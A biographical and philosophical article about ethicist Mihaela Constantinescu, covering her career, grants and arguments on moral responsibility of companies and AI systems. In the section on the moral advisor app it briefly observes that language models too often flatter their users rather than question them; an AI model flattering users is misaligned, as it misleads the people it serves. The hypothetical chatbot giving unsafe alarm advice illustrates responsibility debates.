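# Mihaela Constantinescu, applied ethicist at the University of Bucharest: career and work on moral responsibility

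## Education, posts and the move from business ethics to AI

Mihaela Constantinescu is a Romanian philosopher who works on moral responsibility, particularly who can rightly be blamed when a company or an AI system causes harm. She is a lecturer at the University of Bucharest's Faculty of Philosophy and executive director of its Research Centre in Applied Ethics (CCEA). Before that, she worked for more than fifteen years as a communications consultant for companies, government bodies and charities, according to her university faculty profile. Her early research was on companies, and her work on AI grew out of it from about 2019.

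Constantinescu's question about moral responsibility stayed much the same as she moved from business ethics to AI. In an interview with ICUB, the research institute of the University of Bucharest, she cited the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Volkswagen's breach of emissions standards and asked, "Who and how much do we blame in such instances?" A few years later, in *De câțiva ani am construit, la Centrul de Cercetare în Etică Aplicată* (2023), the university's interview with her and three colleagues, she asked who is morally responsible for the decisions of AI systems that learn from experience and produce results their own engineers cannot fully anticipate.

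### Moral responsibility and the responsibility gap

Being morally responsible for an action or outcome means being a fitting target of praise or blame for it. This is separate from legal liability. A court can order a firm to pay for damage that nobody there could have prevented, and a person can deserve blame for a betrayal that breaks no law. Anything that can be morally responsible for what it does is a moral agent. Adult humans are the standard example, and philosophers disagree about whether companies or machines could ever be moral agents.

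Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, and both go back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the agent acted freely or had relevant control over what happened. The epistemic condition requires that the agent knew, or could have known, the circumstances and implications of the action. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure at the wheel fails the control condition. A nurse who injects a drug that the factory mislabelled fails the epistemic condition, unless something about the vial should have made her check.

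In a 2004 article about machines that learn, Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where blame seems called for but no one meets the conditions for bearing it. With an ordinary machine, he argued, we can blame the operator who misused it or the manufacturer who built it badly. But if a machine keeps changing its behaviour after it leaves the factory, we can blame neither, because the manufacturer cannot predict what it will do and the operator cannot control it closely enough. Unless the machine is itself a moral agent, no one can be held responsible.

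When a company does harm, there are plenty of people to blame, and perhaps the company too, so the difficulty is how to divide the blame. Constantinescu described to ICUB a "ping-pong game" in which employees point to the organisation and the organisation points to its employees. Matthias raised a different problem, doubting that there was anyone to blame. In practice, both problems can leave no one answering for the harm.

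### From public relations to the Faculty of Philosophy

According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, last updated in December 2025, Constantinescu took a first degree in communication studies in 2006 at SNSPA, a Bucharest university for politics and public administration. She took a second degree, in philosophy, at the University of Bucharest in 2007, and a master's in cultural studies in 2008. She began doing public relations in 2004 as a volunteer for a European students' association, and joined the Romanian branch of the agency Grayling in 2008. From 2009 to 2021 she was an expert in public communication at ANCOM, the state communications regulator.

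She also began her research in 2009, when she became a member of CCEA and took up a doctoral fellowship at the university, supervised by the centre's founder, Valentin Mureșan. For twelve years she did philosophy alongside a day job in a public authority. She told ICUB that working inside several organisations and advising many more, in fields from media and education to consumer goods and IT, led her to study ethics within them.

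She received her doctorate magna cum laude in 2013 for a thesis titled "The Moral Responsibility of Organizations". She did part of the research at Rotterdam School of Management, Erasmus University, where she worked with Muel Kaptein, a professor of business ethics. Also that year, she and Mureșan published a Romanian book on the mechanisms and instruments institutions can use to build ethics into how they run, and she published her own empirical study of ethics programmes in Romanian organisations.

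In 2021, eight years after her doctorate, Constantinescu left ANCOM for a lectureship in the Department of Practical Philosophy and History of Philosophy. She became executive director of CCEA the same year. In 2023 and 2024 she also directed CARFIA, the university's centre for academic integrity.

CCEA belongs to the Faculty of Philosophy and is about twenty years old. The University of Bucharest's *Centrul de Cercetare în Etică Aplicată, reprezentat în rețeaua europeană de promovare* (2025) presents it as the only institution in Romania for the systematic study of ethics, from classical moral theory to bioethics and the ethics of business, the environment and AI. This is the university's description of its own centre, though the centre has certainly won European funding on a scale that is rare for Romanian philosophy. Its director is Emilian Mihailov, not Constantinescu, according to the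 University of Oxford's *Assoc Prof. Emilian Mihailov*. He is an associate professor in the same faculty and another of Mureșan's doctoral students, and works mainly on moral psychology.

There is no sign that her position changed in 2026. The examination timetable for June 2026, on the same web page as the University of Bucharest's *Florin Cojocariu, masterand al programului Analytic Philosophy, participă la conferința internațională PaMoSA*, still lists her as a lecturer. The course she was examining that month was business ethics, so she has not given up that subject for AI. The latest document confirming that she is executive director is the CV of December 2025. In November 2026 she was still coordinating the Bucharest side of a European project, as CCEA announced in *Comunicat de presă* (2026), a press release on the site of the national news agency, Agerpres.

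### What the grants paid for

Her move from business ethics to AI is easiest to date from her grants. From February 2019 to January 2020 she held a postdoctoral fellowship at ICUB for a project on virtue ethics and moral responsibility in organisations. Virtue ethics, an approach traced to Aristotle, judges conduct by the character and practical judgement it expresses. She planned to combine it with a branch of management research that studies "virtuousness" in whole organisations, and so to connect the responsibility of individuals with that of the organisation they work for. The project abstract, in ICUB's *Mihaela Constantinescu Șimon*, does not mention AI.

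She told ICUB that she conceived her next project, on AI, during that fellowship and that she took the idea to the Romanian Young Academy. The academy, a new body for early-career researchers at the university, admitted her among its first members. The project, "Moral responsibility in the XXIst century: challenges from AI", ran from 2020 to 2022 with funding from two German foundations, Stiftung Mercator and the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation.

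The first grant Constantinescu led with her own team was "Collective moral responsibility: from organizations to artificial systems. Re-assessing the Aristotelian framework" (CoMoRe), whose title reflects her move from business ethics to AI. UEFISCDI, the Romanian public agency that funds university research, gave it 85,000 euros for 2021 and 2022. The grant's reference number contains the year 2019, and she told ICUB that some applications from her fellowship year were still on a reserve list. CoMoRe was probably one of them. If so, she planned to extend the theory from companies to machines well before she had the funding.

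The team derived conditions for moral agency from Aristotle and concluded that current and near-future AI systems do not meet them. Responsibility therefore falls on the people who adopt the systems and act on their output. In the University of Bucharest interview, Constantinescu added that this responsibility has a strongly collective side, and that organisations are central to it because they have more influence than any individual over how AI is designed and used. This connects to her earlier subject, since holding organisations responsible requires an account of how an organisation can bear responsibility. UEFISCDI rated the finished project "Excellent".

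She then received her largest grant, about 1.5 million euros from the European Research Council (ERC) for 2024 to 2028, for work on AI avatars of real people. She also leads the Romanian team in NIHAI ("Norms of Assertion in Linguistic Human-AI Interaction"). Norms of assertion are the rules for when a speaker may put something forward as true, for instance only with good evidence. The researchers want to know whether people hold chatbots to the same rules as human speakers, how people react when a chatbot breaks them, and whether the answers vary between languages and cultures. They plan to use the findings to derive design principles for chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce language, and to try these principles out on Reporter, project partner Polaris News's tool for lay journalists. ERA-LEARN's *Norms in language-based Human-AI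 Interaction* lists the project as running from 1 March 2025 to 29 February 2028; Constantinescu's CV gives the years as 2025 to 2027.

Constantinescu's CV lists "funding 1 mil EUR" beside her role as head of the Romanian NIHAI team, but this is the budget of the whole consortium. The University of Bucharest announced that the consortium had won just over one million euros, which four universities share: Graz (the lead, under the philosopher Markus Kneer), Zurich, the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, and Bucharest. The announcement has no breakdown by team. The total of more than 2.5 million euros at the head of her list of grants is correct only if it includes the full NIHAI budget, since the ERC grant and CoMoRe together come to less than 1.6 million.

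HERA, the European humanities network behind the funding call, describes four papers from the project on its page *NIHAI*. In one, Kneer and Viehoff found that people facing hard trade-offs were more likely to want an AI system than a human to choose the fair option at the expense of overall benefit. In the paper closest to Constantinescu's concerns, Cristina Voinea of the Bucharest team and her co-authors argue that companies can still bear responsibility when their chatbots contribute to harm, because they keep meaningful control and oversight after release. If they are right, Matthias's argument applies less strongly to chatbots than to machines that their makers no longer control after they leave the factory. CCEA arranged a workshop on responsibility in human-AI communication for 19 and 20 November 2026 in Bucharest, with the psychologist Bertram Malle of Brown University among the speakers.

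### Collaborators

Seven of the ten journal articles on Constantinescu's CV have co-authors, a high proportion for a philosopher. Her colleague Radu Uszkai told the University of Bucharest that CCEA had built a culture of co-authorship in a discipline long dominated by the figure of the solitary thinker.

Kaptein is Constantinescu's longest-standing collaborator. They have written about the responsibility of companies and the people in them since 2015, and in 2025 they extended the discussion to LLMs. In November 2019 she used her fellowship to bring him to Romania for the first time, for a round table on academic integrity and a lecture at CCEA.

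The CoMoRe team consisted of Constantinescu, Voinea, Uszkai and Constantin Vică. They wrote three articles together on AI and responsibility in 2021 and 2022, including one about children's friendships with robots. Vică is a philosopher of computing and now a vice-rector of the university. He was CCEA's deputy director from 2017 to 2023 and has been a researcher on Constantinescu's ERC project since 2024, according to the University of Bucharest's *Associate Prof. Constantin Vică, PhD*. Uszkai (2026) lists in his résumé a postdoctoral research position on the ERC project and a lectureship at the Bucharest University of Economic Studies. An economist at that university is also called Mihaela Constantinescu, and search results tend to mix up the two women.

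Her collaborators outside Romania include Roger Crisp, a moral philosopher at Oxford, who wrote with her on whether robots can be virtuous. Stefano Dafarra of the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia co-wrote her 2025 conference chapter on avatars with her, Uszkai and two others. She also has contacts in the arts. Marinos Koutsomichalis, who directs a media arts laboratory at the Cyprus University of Technology, was to lead an interactive session titled "(A)I do (not?) Care" at the November 2026 workshop.

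### Prizes, editing and public work

One of the CoMoRe articles, *Understanding responsibility in Responsible AI*, won the University of Bucharest Senate's prize for the most prestigious humanities article of 2022, along with the Senate's grand prize. Constantinescu said in the University of Bucharest interview that the grand prize had never gone to the humanities before. She saw it as evidence against the belief that philosophers cannot produce measurable results in highly ranked journals. In 2023 she received the "Universitaria" research prize at a national gala, and UEFISCDI has rewarded her publications three times since 2015.

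Since 2025 she has been an associate editor for the AI ethics section of *Science and Engineering Ethics*. She has reviewed for academic journals since 2014, including the *Journal of Business Ethics* and *Philosophy & Technology*. In April 2025 the ERC and the association of its grant holders chose her as their ambassador for Romania. Ambassadors make the case to politicians, the media and local communities for funding basic research. In the 2023 interview, she and Vică had already called Romanian research badly underfunded and asked the university to give productive researchers more time by cutting their teaching hours.

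Her work on academic integrity began before she directed CARFIA. With Socaciu, Vică and other colleagues, she co-wrote *Etică și integritate academică* ("Academic Ethics and Integrity"), a coursebook that came out of a 2018 university programme on quality, integrity and transparency. It is free to read in Romanian, and a second edition appeared in 2023.

Two short texts on AI are for a wider public. The first, "AI, moral externalities, and soft regulation", is a four-page contribution to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a brochure that the National Commission of Romania for UNESCO published after UNESCO adopted a global recommendation on the subject. In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, such as neighbours who breathe a factory's smoke. In the foreword, Madlen Șerban, the commission's secretary general, asks what harmful side effects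 AI has "in terms of moral externalities, not economic externalities", and this is evidently Constantinescu's theme. "Soft regulation" normally means codes and recommendations without legal force, such as the UNESCO recommendation. That document's position is close to Constantinescu's own. It states that final responsibility must always lie with humans and that AI systems should not have legal personality.

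The second text is a chapter, "AI cannot escape BIAS. So, what's next?", that Constantinescu wrote for the publication of EthicAI=LABS, a project of the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, in six cities of south-eastern Europe. She was a mentor on the project in 2022. The chapter's premise, as its title indicates, is that bias in AI has to be managed because nobody can remove it altogether. Constantinescu also says she has had more than ten policy and consultancy collaborations with public bodies and companies, including the Chamber of Deputies of the Romanian parliament, the OECD and Google Romania, but she doesn't give their dates or subjects. Her most definite practical proposal, made in the 2023 interview, is that engineering students take courses in the humanities and social sciences and that specialists who build AI systems receive training in moral reasoning.

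## Can an organisation be blamed? From companies to the developers of language models

*Attributions of moral responsibility* (Constantinescu, 2013) tests companies against conditions that Aristotle set for individual people in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Constantinescu published it in the year she finished her thesis on the moral responsibility of organisations, and she has returned to this framework in much of her later work, on AI as well as on companies.

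### Aristotle's conditions

Aristotle says that we praise and blame people for what they do voluntarily, and that we pardon them, and sometimes pity them, for what they do involuntarily. An action is voluntary if it originates in the person who does it and that person knows the particular circumstances, so the two excuses are force and ignorance.

Force, strictly speaking, means that the cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when the wind or captors carry someone off. Threats and emergencies are harder to classify. A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm would never do it in calm weather, but he moves his own arms and chooses to at that moment. Aristotle calls such actions mixed and thinks they are closer to voluntary ones. The act is still the captain's own, even if we forgive him or praise him for saving his crew.

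Ignorance excuses people only when they are mistaken about particulars, such as what they are doing, to whom, or with what instrument. Someone who gives a sick man a drink to cure him but kills him with it may have this excuse. Not knowing right from wrong is no excuse, and neither is ignorance that people bring on themselves. Aristotle notes that lawmakers doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober. They also punished people who were ignorant through carelessness and could have taken care.

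Children and animals act voluntarily too, but Aristotle denies that they make decisions in his sense. He describes a decision as a deliberate desire, which follows deliberation about how to reach an end by means within our power. He thinks decisions reveal character better than actions do. He also holds people partly responsible for their character, because they formed it by acting as they did. He compares them to a man who has thrown a stone and cannot call it back, although it was up to him whether to throw it.

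The modern control and epistemic conditions correspond roughly to the absence of these two excuses. In *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, Constantinescu (2025) also includes some of Aristotle's deliberation in the epistemic condition. She holds that a responsible agent needs both the relevant information and the capacity to deliberate about the circumstances and implications of the action. A company or machine would therefore not meet the condition merely by storing information.

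### Companies as secondary moral agents

Constantinescu concluded in 2013 that corporations can meet Aristotle's criteria because they are "secondary moral agents" and have internal mechanisms such as corporate practices. The business ethicist Patricia Werhane had used the idea of secondary agency in the 1980s. A company acts only through people, so its agency depends on theirs, but its actions are more than a list of theirs. Practices matter because they can do for a company some of what deliberation does for a person. When staff follow a procedure for approving a product, they gather information, weigh it against the company's aims and reach a decision, and the procedure keeps working when the staff change.

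The philosopher Philip Pettit has a well-known example in which blaming everyone in a company, but not the company itself, would leave something out. Three employees who own a firm must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should buy it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Device works? | Loss bearable? | Buy it? |
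|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employee | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Second employee | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third employee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee's vote against the device is consistent with their own judgements. But each of the three premises has majority support, so the firm rejects a device that its collective judgements favour. If someone then dies, no individual reasoned badly, and the fault is in how the firm combined their views.

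Manuel Velasquez, another business ethicist, has long argued against corporate moral responsibility. He holds that an agent is responsible only for what it brings about through its own intentions and its own body. A company has no body, and the people who carry out its policies are agents in their own right. This is a serious objection for an Aristotelian, because Aristotle says that a voluntary action originates in the agent. It is also hard to see how a company could want anything, although it has targets and incentives. Calling companies secondary agents partly concedes this point, because it implies that their wants come from people. Constantinescu's answer holds if wants of this kind are enough for a decision. Otherwise, "the company is to blame" may be shorthand for blaming the people who set it up and run it.

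### How the company and its staff share blame

Suppose a company makes gas boilers. A test engineer finds that the carbon monoxide alarm fails in three of forty units in freezing weather. Her manager, whose bonus depends on shipping before winter, tells her to record the result as "pending". Under company procedure, a pending result does not delay a shipment, and it appears as a pass in the monthly report to the board. In January one of the boilers poisons a family.

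The manager knew about the fault and decided to ship, so he has neither of Aristotle's excuses. The engineer was afraid of losing her job, which makes hers a mixed action. We might be lenient with her, but nobody physically forced her. The directors didn't know about the fault, but they had approved a report that hid unfinished tests, so their ignorance looks careless. The company's own part is its procedure, under which a product with a known fault would have shipped whoever was working there.

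In *Mutually Enhancing Responsibility* (2015), Constantinescu and Kaptein argue that individual and corporate responsibility interact and can strengthen each other. On this view, the manager's blame for the poisoning does not necessarily reduce the company's.

Aristotle's two excuses suggest how this could happen at the boiler company. If the directors give every test engineer the power to stop a shipment and a direct line to the board, an engineer who keeps quiet has much less of an excuse, because she could have acted safely. If she speaks up, the board knows about the fault and the company can no longer plead ignorance. Both the engineer and the company become more responsible, and neither at the other's expense. Conversely, a company that punishes staff for reporting bad news gives them a partial excuse for silence and keeps itself ignorant, although it is to blame for that ignorance.

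This is a good answer to the "ping-pong game" that Constantinescu described to ICUB. If blame is not a fixed quantity, blaming someone else does not reduce your own blame. But courts and compensation funds have to divide a fixed sum, and knowing that two parties are both more responsible is little help in dividing it.

Constantinescu and Kaptein's *Virtue and virtuousness in organizations* (2021) offers guidelines for using virtue to ascribe responsibility to individuals and organisations, which Constantinescu had planned to develop in her postdoctoral fellowship. Kaptein's earlier model of "corporate ethical virtues" describes what good character could mean for a company. He and Constantinescu also discussed the model in a 2015 book chapter on standards of corporate social responsibility. In this model, an ethical company has clear rules, managers who follow them, and staff who support them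 and have the time and means to comply. People can see what their colleagues do, they can raise problems openly, and misconduct has consequences.

The boiler company does badly on several of these. Its shipping deadline left no time for repeat tests, its report hid the results, and its engineer could not raise the problem. Judging the company's character also means asking whether this was typical. If the company normally stops shipments when tests fail, the manager acted against its practices and most of the blame is his. If it usually wrote "pending" to get products shipped, it deserves far more of the blame. The manager still has no excuse, since on Aristotle's view he helped to form the habits he was following.

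In assigning blame, a company's character is most useful for telling an accident from a pattern. It is less useful for judging how bad a single act was, because a well-run company can do something terrible once, and its good record should not protect it.

### The M3 approach to language models

Constantinescu and Kaptein extended this work to LLMs in *Responsibility gaps, LLMs & organisations* (2025). They approach AI harms through "many hands", an old problem in business ethics. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) defines it as a situation where something bad happens at a company, but so many people were involved that no individual is clearly responsible. Constantinescu and Kaptein call their approach "M3", for many agents, many levels and many interactions.

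LLM products suit this treatment because several organisations usually build each one. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) describes a customer service chatbot for which one organisation provides the underlying model, another hosts it, and a third adds safety filters and specialist knowledge. Users then shape the chatbot further through their conversations. A change to one component can affect the others.

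Suppose the boiler company puts a chatbot like this on its support page. A customer writes that her alarm keeps going off, and the chatbot tells her how to silence it. The agents include the model's developer, the hosting firm and the boiler company, along with the people who work for them. They act at different levels, since an engineer may choose training examples while a company sets the policy on when to release a model. The interactions between these agents may matter most. The developer may have trained the model to be helpful, assuming that customers would add their own safety filters, while the boiler company assumed that the model was already safe. We might find little wrong if we looked at either firm alone.

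Constantinescu and Kaptein conclude that organisations that develop LLMs should bear a broader share of responsibility for the harms. There is a good case for this. A developer's decisions about training and testing affect every product that uses its model, whereas the boiler company's decisions affect only its own customers. The developer is also likely to know more about how the model fails, so it is less able to plead ignorance. And if responsibility is not a fixed quantity, giving more of it to the developer does not excuse the boiler company.

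Developers can reply that an LLM is a general-purpose technology and they cannot answer for everything people do with it. Grimmelmann and Widder (2024), in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find this puzzling. They ask why a technology's other uses should outweigh its harmful ones. They think the excuse works in some circumstances and set out six factors that determine when. It looks weak in the chatbot case, because customer service is one of the most ordinary uses of an LLM and any developer would expect it.

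Competition is a harder problem for the approach. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* argues that if the ethical problems of LLMs are tied to competitive incentives, voluntary corporate responsibility will not solve them, and governments need rules that make responsible conduct stable under market conditions. A developer that tests for six more months may lose its customers to one that doesn't. In Aristotle's terms, this makes a hasty release a mixed action, like throwing the cargo overboard. The developer can still deserve blame, but blame alone is unlikely to change what other developers do.

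### Is the AI problem just the old one?

If LLM harms are a case of many hands, AI may not have created a new problem of responsibility. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues this in *Uncovering the gap*. He thinks the responsibility gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on how we understand the agency of AI systems. Either we keep looking for responsible individuals and face the problem of many hands, or we give up on individuals and accept that collectives can be responsible agents.

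Constantinescu and Kaptein can agree with much of this, since they also start from the problem of many hands. But they have no reason to choose between individuals and companies, because they argue in their 2015 article that both can be responsible together for the same outcome. M3 also covers agents at more than one level.

The reduction also seems to overlook how hard an LLM's answers are to predict. At the boiler company, the engineer knew about the alarms and the directors knew how the report worked, so anyone who had combined these facts could have seen the danger. With an LLM, everyone involved could pool what they know and still fail to predict a particular answer. This was Matthias's original worry, and dividing responsibility more carefully does not remove it, because that assumes there is responsibility to divide.

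Aristotle's example of the drunk offender may partly answer this worry. The offender may not know what he is doing when he commits the offence, but he knew what drink does to people when he started drinking. Similarly, a developer that cannot predict a given answer can still know, when it chooses to release its model, that the model sometimes gives dangerous advice. Gong (2025) proposes a similar rule for cases where no one seems responsible for a bad outcome. He would place responsibility mainly on people who intentionally and voluntarily did what made the situation uncontrolled and who expected to benefit personally from doing so. Gong thinks every responsibility gap involves at least one such agent. This seems too strong, since a volunteer might release a free model with nothing to gain from it, but a company that sells access to its model fits the rule well.

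### Too many responsible parties

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, takes the opposite view from Matthias. He thinks that when AI causes harm, a great many people are responsible, and that the difficulty is deciding what to do about all of them.

His argument depends on a weaker kind of responsibility than blameworthiness, which he calls strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. In his main example, taken from Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not at fault, but it would be callous of him to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

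Kiener then imagines a self-driving car. Carol's software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Carol and Dan both contributed and had a duty to guard against crashes, so both must answer for it. The same goes for testers, regulators, designers and safety consultants. There are too many people to hold them all answerable in practice, and Kiener thinks picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

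Constantinescu is mostly asking about blame, so this threatens her position less than it first appears to. Her survey of the literature includes Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's distinction between several responsibility gaps, among them gaps in culpability and moral accountability. Kiener may have closed the accountability gap but left the culpability gap open. He replies that once a fair system of answerability exists, it is unclear why we would still need blame, except where an investigation finds fault. That sounds right for the lorry driver. In the chatbot case, much depends on what counts as fault. If releasing an unpredictable model can itself be careless, an investigation will often find fault.

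Kiener's dilemma is also a useful test of M3, which singles out one kind of party. Constantinescu and Kaptein need a non-arbitrary reason for choosing developers, and the size of the developers' causal contribution does not provide one. Kiener, following Sara Bernstein, shows that who contributes more depends on the theory of causation. If causing something means transferring energy to it, a person whose act was enough on its own contributes more than a person who needed help. If it means making a difference, the order is reversed, because when two acts are each enough to cause a harm, the harm would have happened even if one of them had not. The better reasons for choosing developers are what they know about their models, what they can change and what they earn. Kiener's view allows this, since he accepts that the people with the most responsibility may be the right ones to approach first.

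Starting with organisations also makes practical sense. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, point out that the people who work on autonomous systems rarely have roles in which they must answer to those the systems harm. The customer with the boiler alarm will never find the engineer who chose the training examples, but she can find the company, which can explain itself, pay her and change the model. Their argument also poses a problem for Constantinescu, though. They say that machines cannot be vulnerable to blame because they lack the necessary moral and emotional experience, and a company has no feelings either. Constantinescu would have to reply that a company can be vulnerable through its people, who can feel ashamed of what it did and have the power to change it.

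## Can an AI system be blamed?

Constantinescu thinks a company can deserve blame but an AI system cannot. She argued for her view of AI in four papers from 2021 and 2022, three with the CoMoRe team and one with Crisp. All four appeared before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so some of their premises describe systems much weaker than today's LLMs.

### Responsible AI and practical wisdom

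The 2021 paper is about "Responsible AI", a phrase that policymakers and companies used for everything from privacy to transparency. Constantinescu and her three colleagues asked what moral responsibility would mean here and found it difficult to assign. Many philosophers refuse to hold an AI system responsible, because it has no consciousness or emotions, or because it would make a convenient scapegoat. Holding developers responsible is difficult because of Matthias's responsibility gap, the problem of many hands, and the "many things" involved, since one AI system combines software from many sources.

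Constantinescu and her colleagues reject what they call a top-down approach, which tries to avoid the problem by building a moral theory into the machine, such as a list of duties or a rule to maximise happiness. Duties conflict, and a list doesn't settle which should take priority. Kant's theory applies to beings who can set moral laws for themselves, which an AI system cannot do. They also point out that people in different parts of the world disagree about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, although this doesn't prove that every answer is equally good.

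They prefer a bottom-up approach, which starts from particular situations and the communities where people face them, and find it in Aristotle. He distinguishes virtues of character, such as courage, from dianoetic virtues, which belong to the intellect. Practical wisdom is the dianoetic virtue that deals with context. A doctor who knows that honesty matters still needs practical wisdom to judge how much to tell a frightened patient.

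Constantinescu and her co-authors argue that AI systems may acquire the dianoetic (intellectual) virtues that need only study, but that practical wisdom also needs practice. They add that virtues of character grow out of desires, which AI systems lack. They conclude that responsibility stays with people, and the paper recommends ethical training for developers and better organisations for them to work in.

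The point about practice was more convincing in 2021. LLMs learn mostly from examples, and they adapt to context far better than a program that follows fixed rules. The point about desire doesn't depend on performance, because a system could give excellent answers without wanting anything. But the argument has a different problem, which is that if responsibility required practical wisdom, foolish and wicked people would escape blame. Constantinescu needs the weaker claim that a responsible agent must be able to acquire practical wisdom, and then she has to show that AI systems can't.

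### A test for moral agency

In "Blame It on the AI?" (2022), the same four philosophers turned Aristotle's conditions into a "Moral Responsibility Test". They split the control condition into causation and freedom, and the epistemic condition into knowledge and deliberation. A morally responsible agent must:

- bring about the outcome by doing, or failing to do, something that it starts and controls (causation);
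- act on its own will and intention, without physical or psychological coercion (freedom);
- know the relevant details of the situation (knowledge);
- be able to judge the moral significance of acting or not acting, in light of a purpose (deliberation).

Causation and freedom make something an agent, which it must be before knowledge and deliberation can make it a moral agent. Constantinescu and her colleagues think that debates about AI often ask whether a machine could reason morally without first asking whether it acts at all.

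A full moral agent has to meet all four conditions. An adult who normally meets them can still fall short at times, for example under threat, and is then less responsible. The conditions come in degrees, and the paper offers them as rules of thumb, with no formula for a threshold. It also presents the test as a flowchart and as simple code, so that an app could guide users through the questions.

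### Adam consults a moral advisor

The paper applies the test to artificial moral advisors, which were hypothetical AI systems in 2022, meant to help people make moral decisions. Constantinescu and her colleagues borrowed a design from Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu. The user answers questions about what seems right in various situations, and the system works out moral rules to suit that user, within limits set by experts.

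They also adapted a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If the doctors do nothing, Zack will die and his organs will save three people. If they intervene, he may live another ten years with a low quality of life. Zack is a utilitarian who has always put other people's interests before his own. Adam doesn't know what to do, so he installs an advisor app and follows its suggestion.

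On causation, they say that Adam started the process, since he picked up the app to help him make a decision and gave or refused consent himself. Even if he had no preference and simply obeyed the app, it would only have been his instrument. The point about consent assumes that the app can only advise. Today's AI agents carry out tasks themselves, and one with access to the hospital's systems might file the consent form. A person would still have set the agent its task, but people also set a company's purposes, and Constantinescu counts companies as secondary moral agents. She could reply that a company's decisions pass through people who can deliberate, but then the difference between companies and AI is deliberation, not causation.

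The argument about freedom is the weakest. The app depends on its training data and on Adam's stated preferences, which it cannot change. Constantinescu and her colleagues compare it to a voter threatened with death, rather than one who has only read a newspaper article praising a candidate. But the threatened voter wants to vote differently, and nothing suggests that the app wants anything. It would be better to say that the app has no will that could be coerced. The fixed preferences also come from Giubilini and Savulescu's design. An LLM can question what its user claims to value, although it too often flatters the user instead.

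On knowledge, the paper says that the app depends on what Adam tells it and may miss important facts about Zack unless someone has programmed it to ask. This point has dated badly, because an LLM asks follow-up questions that nobody scripted and could read years of Zack's letters if Adam supplied them. The paper adds that a human advisor draws on her own life to decide what to ask. That is still true, but it is unclear why it should matter if the app's questions are just as good.

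The argument about deliberation is much stronger. The app has no moral experience or character of its own, so it cannot have practical wisdom. Better advice would not change this, because the objection is to how the app arrives at its advice. The other three arguments also seem to depend on this one.

Constantinescu and her colleagues conclude that the app fails all four conditions and that only humans can be responsible for what happens to Zack. They expect the same to be true of more autonomous moral machines in the near future. They leave open how to divide responsibility among the humans, who include Adam, the developers and the experts.

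### Would people pass the test?

Vallor and Vierkant think that tests like this one focus on the wrong conditions. In *Find the Gap* they call the control and epistemic conditions a "red herring", because people often fail them too. They cite experiments in which images influenced people's votes and moral judgements despite being shown too briefly to notice, though they add that researchers dispute how well such findings replicate. People also make up reasons for their actions without realising they are doing so.

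They use a medical example to argue that whether someone must answer for a mistake depends on her relation to the patient rather than on how well she understands the mistake. A doctor who misses a diagnosis and cannot say why, even in hindsight, still has to answer to her patient, and both of them know it. Now suppose that an AI system makes the same mistake, and that the only medic involved checks samples of its results as part of a large team. Nobody clearly owes the patient an answer. But if that medic had invented, built and deployed the system alone, she would have to answer for the mistake, even though she understood the diagnosis no better.

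Vallor and Vierkant see responsible agency as a skill that people maintain through practice and other people's reactions. They compare it to mountain biking, not to a fixed trait like lactose intolerance. In their view, blame is justified partly because it makes people more careful in future.

This is a good objection to a strict version of the test, but Constantinescu and her colleagues can reply that they ask only for what an agent could reasonably know, and that they allow for degrees. They can also accept much of the alternative, since Aristotle thought that people learn good judgement through practice and guidance. Vallor and Vierkant agree that today's AI systems are not moral agents, because they don't understand moral reasons. So the objection weakens the arguments from freedom and knowledge, but not the one from deliberation.

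### Blaming an AI system that doesn't deserve it

Even if Adam's app doesn't deserve blame, there might be some point in blaming it. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that we have a "pro tanto" reason to blame AI systems, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh.

They look at what blame does for us. They doubt that it could give an AI system what it deserves, because blame doesn't hurt the system, and they don't think hurting the guilty is good in itself anyway. But blame has other uses. If a self-driving car puts speed before pedestrians' safety, a pedestrian who blames it is standing up for her own safety and showing other people what she values. She can do this even if the car doesn't understand her, just as people can condemn slaveholders who died long ago. Blame can also start a conversation about what went wrong, or lead people to stop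 relying on the system. Future AI systems might even learn from it.

None of this contradicts Constantinescu's verdict. Altehenger and Menges separate whether blaming AI makes sense from whether AI is blameworthy, and they accept that blame is fully appropriate only when its target is blameworthy. They add that blaming the innocent is usually wrong because it harms them, and that this reason doesn't apply to a machine that blame cannot harm.

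However, the pedestrian could protest just as well by blaming the manufacturer, which might then fix the car. Altehenger and Menges admit that blaming AI may let designers off too easily. They reply that sometimes nobody else is to blame, or the real culprit can't be reached when a victim needs support. Neither is true of Adam. If his sister asks why their father died and he says the app got it wrong, he avoids her question.

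### Handing over the decision

Constantinescu and her colleagues think that Adam shouldn't have left the decision to the app. They say that doing so presupposes that the app reasons better about morality than he does, and therefore treats the app as a moral agent. The second step doesn't follow. A thermometer detects a fever better than a hand does, but nobody holds it responsible for anything. An app could likewise give reliable moral advice without being an agent.

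Their better argument is that people acquire practical wisdom by making difficult decisions, so those who leave such decisions to an AI lose the chance to acquire it. If Adam never weighs his father's life against the lives of three strangers, he will be no better prepared for the next hard choice. He may also be unable to explain this choice except by repeating what the app told him.

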